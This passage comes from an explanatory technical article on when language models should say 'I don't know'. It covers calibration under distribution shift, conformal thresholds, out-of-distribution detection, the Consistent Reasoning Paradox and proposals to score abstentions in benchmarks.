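Agreement across five samples was much better calibrated than the probability of the name, with a calibration error of 0.10 to 0.12 instead of 0.36 to 0.41. But on news and tweets, the group of answers with the highest agreement was less accurate than groups with lower agreement, so a user who trusted only unanimous answers would have selected a less accurate group.

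On filings, keeping the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence and declining the rest cut the share containing an error from 34% to below 2%. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, so even a perfect signal would have left only about 5% to keep, and none of the signals tested could be used to select a usefully large set of correct sentences. The models tested weren't reasoning models, but the same limit applies to any model given questions it can rarely answer.

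These problems also occur in other neural networks. Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that the calibration of neural networks tends to worsen when the test data differ from the training data. According to Zheng and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues reported in 2020 that confidence in question answering was unreliable on unfamiliar domains.

### A warning is also a prediction

Probes, trained confidence estimates and tuned scores all use past questions to predict whether a new answer is wrong. On an unfamiliar question, that prediction is as untested as the answer, so users have the least evidence that these signals are reliable when they most need a warning.

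A second model trained to predict when the warning will fail has the same problem, because it also learns from past questions. Solving the problem requires evidence about the new question, such as a proof, a check that the answer satisfies the equation, or a correct answer from an expert. The remedies for distribution shift differ mainly in how much of this evidence they collect.

### Reweighting

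If an engineer has new questions but not their answers, she can make the old calibration set resemble them. Each old question gets a weight equal to how common its type is now, divided by how common it was before. She then computes

$$\text{estimated risk} = \frac{\sum_i v_i\, e_i}{\sum_i v_i},$$

where the sums run over the accepted calibration answers, $v_i$ is the weight, and $e_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

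Suppose the calibration set has 900 accepted easy answers with 18 errors and 100 accepted hard ones with 20 errors. If half of the accepted answers are now hard, each hard answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each easy one gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted errors come to 10 for the easy answers and 100 for the hard ones, so the estimated risk is 110/1,000 = 11%, as in the first example.

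The estimate is less certain than it looks, because it relies heavily on the 100 hard answers. A standard formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum v_i)^2/\sum v_i^2$, gives 360 instead of 1,000. With only 10 hard answers in the set, it would be about 40. With none, there would be no hard answers to reweight, so reweighting couldn't have fixed the threshold set only on easy questions.

It also assumes that the error rate within each type stays the same. This is plausible if the same exam questions arrive in different proportions, but much less so if "hard" used to mean hard chemistry and now means hard tax law, or if the prompt has changed. In practice, the engineer has to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to tell old questions from new ones, and that classifier can be wrong.

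### Detectors of unfamiliar input

The simplest way to detect a change in the questions is to track the refusal rate. In the example where the threshold accepts 80% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones, the share of questions answered falls from 74% to 50% as the mix gets harder. An operator can see this drop without knowing the correct answers. But if the new questions mainly produce confident errors, the model keeps answering and the refusal rate stays the same.

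*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested more elaborate detectors on models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the right department for a support ticket. One detector compares how often the model picked each option in its last 50 decisions with the usual frequencies. It caught 95 to 99% of the shifts in which some right answers became much more common than others. Detectors based on the model's confidence or on its activations missed these shifts.

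A question's distance from known questions is an unreliable predictor of error, because models find some unfamiliar questions easy and give confident wrong answers to some familiar-looking ones. Saeed and colleagues therefore left distance out of their error predictor. They used it only to choose which threshold to apply, and that changed little.

A question's distance from the training questions may be more useful for interpreting a model's confidence than for predicting its errors. If the results of Yax and colleagues hold for larger models, high confidence on a question close to the training questions suggests that the answer is right, while high confidence on a distant one mostly suggests that the model would give the same answer again.

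Engineers can also include deliberately unusual questions in the calibration set. Saeed and colleagues used two practice shifts to train and certify their system, then tested it on others with a 10% limit on selective risk. The risk exceeded the limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with their learned score, depending on the model, and in 5 to 15 with the probability of the chosen option. The researchers acknowledge that no guarantee is possible for an unseen shift, so these counts describe only the shifts they tried.

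### Fresh labels

The most dependable remedy is to calibrate on new questions with known answers, and a few hundred may be enough. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* reports the coverage for Llama-3.1-8B when it moved from a hard set of exam questions to an easier one, again with a 10% limit. The old threshold gave 29%, and reweighting raised this to 38%. The next table shows the results of discarding the old data and calibrating on new questions alone.

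| New questions with known answers | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 250 | 68% |
| 500 | 70% |

Twenty-five questions could not have been enough, because certifying a 10% limit with 95% confidence takes at least 29 accepted answers. Mixing the old data with the 500 new questions gave only 42% coverage, because the harder old questions kept the threshold too strict.

The calibration labels have to be accurate. Randomly flipping 5% of Qwen3-4B's labels cut coverage from 85% to 57%, and flipping 10% cut it to 9%. These mistakes made the system more cautious because most flips turned a right answer into an apparent error. A marker who shared the model's misconceptions would instead lead the system to certify a threshold that was too lenient.

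New labels are also hardest to get for questions at the edge of a strong model's competence, where they matter most. An expert may need days to check one of those answers, while checking an answer to a school science question takes seconds. The threshold set with the new labels then has to be reset when the questions change again.

Zollo and colleagues' method is an easier but partial remedy. It tunes confidence on pairs of answers from the model, so an engineer can repeat the tuning on new questions without any labels. Retuning updates the estimate of how often the model would give the same answer again, but doesn't show whether that answer is right.

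### Online adjustment

A system can also adjust its threshold continuously as results come in. Let $q_t$ be the confidence it requires before answering question $t$. After each question it sets

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \gamma\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $e_t$ is 1 if the system gave a wrong answer and 0 if it answered correctly or declined. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, each wrong answer raises the required confidence by 0.0095, and every other question lowers it by 0.0005.

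Once the requirement exceeds 1, the system declines everything and can't make an error, so the requirement can never rise above 1.0095. If it starts at 0.8, it can rise by at most 0.2095 in total. Adding up all the changes over $T$ questions then gives

$$\text{wrong answers} \le 0.05\,T + 21.$$

After 10,000 questions, at most 5.2% can have received a wrong answer. This bound holds for any sequence of questions, however much they change, so it does not require the questions to be exchangeable.

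However, the system must find out promptly whether each answer it gave was right, which may be possible for a coding assistant that runs tests but usually isn't for a chatbot that gives legal advice. The bound also holds only on average over time. On a topic where the model is always wrong, the requirement falls while the system declines to answer, until it gives another wrong answer about once every 20 questions. As with conformal risk control, the bound limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, so the error rate among the answers given can be much higher.

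### Soundness or coverage

A shift in the questions that makes a system accept more wrong answers is much more dangerous than one that only makes it decline more often. A check is sound if it accepts wrong answers no more often than its guarantee allows, which for a certificate means never. The table applies this distinction to the counterparts of each numerical tool.

| Numerical tool | Counterpart for a reasoning model | What a shift can cost |
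|---|---|---|
| Residual | Proof checker or other sound verifier | Coverage only |
| Residual | Learned verifier | Reliability, since its error rates can change |
| Condition number | Sensitivity to rewording | Reliability of any threshold on it |
| Adaptive refinement | Agreement between samples | Reliability of any threshold on it |
| Error estimate | Stated confidence or a probe | Reliability, often severely |
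| Rigorous bound | Certified threshold | The guarantee, if the questions get harder |

The verifier for greatest common divisors keeps its zero selective risk on any numbers, and Lean checks unusual theorems as reliably as familiar ones. But a language model that translates users' questions into formal statements may make more mistakes on unfamiliar kinds of question, and Lean can't detect those mistakes.

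Rewording and agreement, by contrast, were never sound. Both measure how consistent a model's answers are with one another, whatever the topic. But the threshold for trusting an answer, say 80% agreement, comes from past questions, and on a new topic the model may have more misconceptions that it repeats in every sample and under every rewording.

With a certified threshold, a shift to easier questions usually lowers coverage, as when the threshold set on hard questions rejected every easy one. Harder questions can push the error rate above the certified limit, and the system may keep answering at nearly the same rate. Without labels for the new questions, an operator can't reliably tell whether a change in coverage reflects appropriate caution or a signal that has stopped working.

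## Are there proven limits on knowing when to say "I don't know"?

Better signals and fresh labels would prevent many of the failures described so far, but some failures are unavoidable. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* that any computer program that always answers must be wrong infinitely often on certain arithmetic problems. Their result, the Consistent Reasoning Paradox, has five parts and applies to every program, however large or well trained.

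### Two treatments

Their main example is a dosing problem. A patient needs a total dose of 1 from treatments A and B, which deliver $a$ and $b$ units per second. How long should she spend on each to finish as soon as possible? If the times are $x$ and $y$, the task is to

$$\text{minimise } x + y \quad \text{subject to} \quad ax + by = 1,\; x, y \ge 0.$$

She should use only the faster treatment, so the problem is to find the larger of the two rates. With $a = 1/10$ and $b = 1/2$, treatment B alone takes 2 seconds and treatment A alone takes 10. If the rates are equal, every split takes the same time, so any split is correct.

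That is easy for 1/10 and 1/2, but hard when each number is given as a computer program. The idea comes from Alan Turing's 1936 work on computable numbers. Given any whole number $n$, the program returns a fraction within $2^{-n}$ of the number it describes. Many programs can describe the same number. For 1/2, one might always return 0.5 and another might return 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the paper's sense, a system reasons consistently if it always answers and never gets one description of a problem right and an equivalent one wrong.

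In the formal version, at least one of the rates is exactly 1/2 and neither is higher. The rates can therefore tie only at 1/2, although infinitely many pairs of programs describe that tie.

### Comparing two intervals

The natural method is to compute both numbers more and more precisely until they differ:

1. Start with $n = 1$ and run both programs to get an approximation of each rate.
2. If the approximations differ by more than $2 \times 2^{-n}$, stop and choose the treatment with the larger one.
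3. Otherwise, increase $n$ by 1 and repeat.

Each approximation is off by at most $2^{-n}$, so the true rate lies in an interval that extends $2^{-n}$ on either side of the approximation. If the two approximations differ by more than twice that distance, their intervals don't overlap. The table shows some of the steps for rates of 0.5 and 0.49, with programs that happen to return the exact values.

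| $n$ | Interval for A | Interval for B | Overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4375 to 0.5625 | 0.4275 to 0.5525 | yes |
| 7 | 0.4922 to 0.5078 | 0.4822 to 0.4978 | yes |
| 8 | 0.4961 to 0.5039 | 0.4861 to 0.4939 | no |

This is adaptive refinement with a rigorous bound, like those interval arithmetic provides. The separated intervals prove which rate is higher, and anyone can check the proof by rerunning the two programs. Halving the gap between the rates adds about one step, so a gap of one in a trillion takes at most 42 steps.

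If the rates are equal, both intervals always contain 1/2, so they never separate and the procedure never stops. It can't establish that the rates are equal either, because at any step $n$ they could still differ by an amount too small to detect.

A programmer could get around this if each problem came in only one description, known in advance. The programmer could store the tie's description with an answer, say treatment A. In every other case the rates differ, so the comparison finishes. The first part of the paradox is that such a system exists and is right on every problem. Given a different description of the tie, it runs forever, but it never gives a wrong answer.

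### Why a system that always answers must fail

The second part is that no system can answer every description correctly. For any given system, the proof constructs two programs that defeat it. Both return 1/2 while running a copy of the system on the very question that they pose. Once the copy has answered, after $t$ steps in total, the programs change what they return:

- If the answer was treatment B, they lower $b$ to $1/2 - 4^{-t}$, so the right answer is A.
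- If it was anything else, including an even split, they lower $a$ to $1/2 - 4^{-t}$, so the right answer is B.

The values the programs returned earlier are still valid, because $4^{-t}$ is smaller than the error allowed at those steps. The question therefore has a definite answer, and the system got it wrong. If the system never answers, the rates stay equal and it fails by running forever. Reading the programs' code doesn't help the system, because the copy reads the same code and reaches the same conclusion.

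Bastounis and colleagues also show that, in MATLAB, one of these questions needs at most about 3,300 characters more than the system's own code. About 12 more characters are enough to write a trillion different questions of this kind.

Turing's halting problem already implied that a chatbot must sometimes be wrong if it answers every question about whether a program will finish. The dosing problems are strictly easier than the halting problem. For any choice of one description per problem, some system gets them all right, so the errors come from having to accept every description.

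### Checking and explaining the answers

The third part is about a checker that decides whether the system's answer was right. If the checker always gives a verdict, it will also be wrong infinitely often, even when given a correct answer for comparison.

Suppose the system chose B and the checker has established that A is correct. The system was wrong if A is faster, but right if the rates are equal, because then both answers are correct. The checker therefore has to determine whether the rates are equal, which interval comparison can't do. Knowing that A is correct is enough to solve the original problem but not to check the system's answer, so checking is strictly harder than solving here, whereas it is easier with residuals and greatest common divisors.

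Letting the checker flip coins doesn't remove the limit. Suppose such a checker were right more than half the time on every question. A program could then try longer and longer sequences of coin flips until one verdict had more than half of the total probability. That verdict would always be right, which is impossible. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AI cannot be "almost sure" of its answers, but the theorem only rules out a checker that beats 50% on every question. A checker could still be right on 99.9% of the questions that people actually ask.

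The fourth part is that some correct answers have no proof. For example, two programs could return 1/2 while searching for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics, and lower $a$ if they find one. If the axioms are consistent, the rates are equal and "treatment A" is correct. But Kurt Gödel proved that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the answer is correct, and no proof checker could certify it.

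### Giving up after a set time

The fifth part is a positive result. A system that takes a time limit along with the question can accept every description and never be wrong. It compares intervals until they no longer overlap, then gives the answer with a proof. If time runs out first, it says "I don't know". Given enough time, it answers every question in which the rates differ. When the rates are equal, it always says "I don't know", although any answer would have been right.

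The paper's "I don't know" function records which questions such a system can ever answer:

$$\Xi(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system answers } q \text{ for some time limit,}\\ 0 & \text{if it declines } q \text{ for every time limit.} \end{cases}$$

A program can approach this function only from below. Its output for each question starts at 0, changes to 1 if the intervals separate, and never has to change back. An answer is therefore final, but "I don't know" is provisional, because the rates may be equal or the system may have needed one more step. The same doubt arises when an adaptive integration routine reaches its subdivision limit.

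Even a cleverer system couldn't do without the time limit by working out in advance which questions it can't answer. It would have to answer whenever the rates differ and decline whenever they are equal. But in the same construction, the two programs can return 1/2 until the system declines, then lower one of the rates, so that the system has declined a question it should have answered. With a fixed limit, all the system's answers are still correct. A limit of 20 steps, for example, lets it answer whenever the rates differ by more than about 0.000004, but no single limit is enough for every question that has a unique answer.

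In practice, a step limit can leave very few questions undecided. Suppose one rate is 1/2 and the other is equally likely to be anywhere from 1/4 to 1/2. A limit of 10 steps leaves at most 1.6% of questions undecided, and a limit of 20 leaves at most 0.0015%. Selective risk is zero with either limit.

### How far the theorem reaches

The paradox is about the worst case and puts no lower limit on a system's average error. In the example above, a system that guessed whenever it reached a 20-step limit would be wrong on at most 0.0015% of questions.

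The theorem also depends on numbers being given as programs. If a user types 0.5 and 0.49, a system can compare the digits. In the paper's opening example of consistent reasoning, a user asks in two different ways whether someone 179 cm tall is taller than someone 178 cm tall. The theorem doesn't rule out a system that always gets this right, so it doesn't explain the errors models make when someone rewords an ordinary question.

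The failing questions can also be too long for a real model to read. A question that contains a copy of a system with billions of parameters would take up gigabytes. Bastounis and colleagues reply that only the part of the system that does arithmetic has to be copied, though it's unclear how anyone would separate that part from the rest of a neural network. They also argue that a machine with human-level intelligence can't have a maximum input length, because a person could scroll to the end of 000…01 and read the last digit, however long the string was. That may be true of an ideal machine, but a deployed model can reject a question that is too long, which is one way of saying "I don't know".

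An error may hardly matter. In the question built for the proof, the wrong treatment takes only about $4 \times 4^{-t}$ seconds longer than the right one, which is less than four trillionths of a second for $t = 20$. The wrong answer has a tiny backward error, and the problem's condition number grows without limit as the rates approach each other. The error is more serious in pure mathematics, where a theorem may depend on whether two computed numbers are exactly equal.

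The paper also shows ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude answering one dosing question correctly and another incorrectly. Their developers don't publish the models' code, so these can't be the questions the proof constructs. The wrong answers are ordinary mistakes by models from 2024.

### An argument for changing benchmarks

In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) uses the paradox and two experimental findings to argue for new scoring rules. Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for reasoning made models more likely to call tools they didn't have, even when the training contained only school maths problems. Suleymanov and colleagues asked models to revise text that revealed sensitive information. The large models rewrote the passages, while smaller ones cut so much that the text became useless. Ravikumar thinks all three results point to a missing ability to decline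 when an answer isn't warranted.

Four well-known benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, give no credit for declining. Ravikumar proposes scoring right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and publishing rankings for a range of penalties instead of one. Under this proposal, benchmarks would also report how often each model declines, how well calibrated it is, and how it does on questions it should decline.

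To show that the penalty matters, Ravikumar rescored published results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The score is the percentage right minus the penalty times the percentage wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
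| Declines everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Of the eight models that Ravikumar rescored, o1-preview ranks first when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and fifth when it is 2, while Claude 3 Sonnet moves from fourth to first. A system that never answers would outscore all eight under both penalties, because even o1-preview was right on only 47% of the questions it attempted. These models are old, and the best models now have clearly positive net scores on Artificial Analysis's newer test of factual knowledge.

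Ravikumar doesn't apply the theorem directly to language models or treat a confidence threshold as the mathematical "I don't know" function. The paper calls benchmark reform "necessary, not sufficient" for closing the gap that the theorem identifies.

The theorem gives little support even for calling benchmark reform "necessary". The dosing system is trustworthy because it compares intervals and has a time limit, and designing it required no leaderboard. The case for new scoring rules is strong without the paradox, since Kalai and colleagues' simple calculation already shows that current rules reward guessing. Ravikumar also says that if training alone brought errors below 10% on a suitable test of declining to answer, benchmark reform would be useful but not necessary.

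### When can a system detect unfamiliar inputs?

The other proven limits concern detectors of unfamiliar questions. Such a detector trains only on familiar examples, then has to flag inputs from a source it has never seen. Detection is learnable if the error rate of some method approaches the best possible rate as training examples increase, whatever the familiar and unfamiliar sources are.

Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no method can learn to detect questions from an unfamiliar source if the sources can be anything. The difficulty arises when both sources produce some identical questions. If 10% of these come from the unfamiliar source, the best policy is to accept them all and be wrong 10% of the time. If 90% do, the best policy is to flag them all. The training examples come only from the familiar source, so they look the same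 in both cases, and collecting more of them doesn't help.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection can be impossible even without overlap, and even if the method's own rule determines how many examples it gets. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many pairs of sources, and some of those pairs put unfamiliar inputs between the examples, just as the spike that numerical integration misses sits between sample points.

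Ranking inputs by how unfamiliar they seem, without choosing a threshold, doesn't avoid the problem. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, which measures the quality of such rankings. It also shows that when the sources don't overlap, detectors based on standard fully connected networks can succeed only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Questions of limited length meet that condition, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ sequences of ten tokens, and in the worst case a detector might need a comparable number of examples.

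Detection becomes possible with stronger assumptions. Suppose that unfamiliar inputs are always more than some known distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. Under this assumption, Garov and Chaudhuri's method accepts an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example. It therefore never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as training examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work as well as they do because real data often have helpful properties like this. But nobody has established such a distance for questions in words.

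A known minimum gap would also remove the paradox in the dosing problem. Suppose the pumps can be set only in increments of 0.001 units per second. Any two different rates then differ by at least 0.001, a difference that interval comparison always detects within 12 steps. If the intervals still overlap after that, the rates are equal, and the system can report this instead of giving up.
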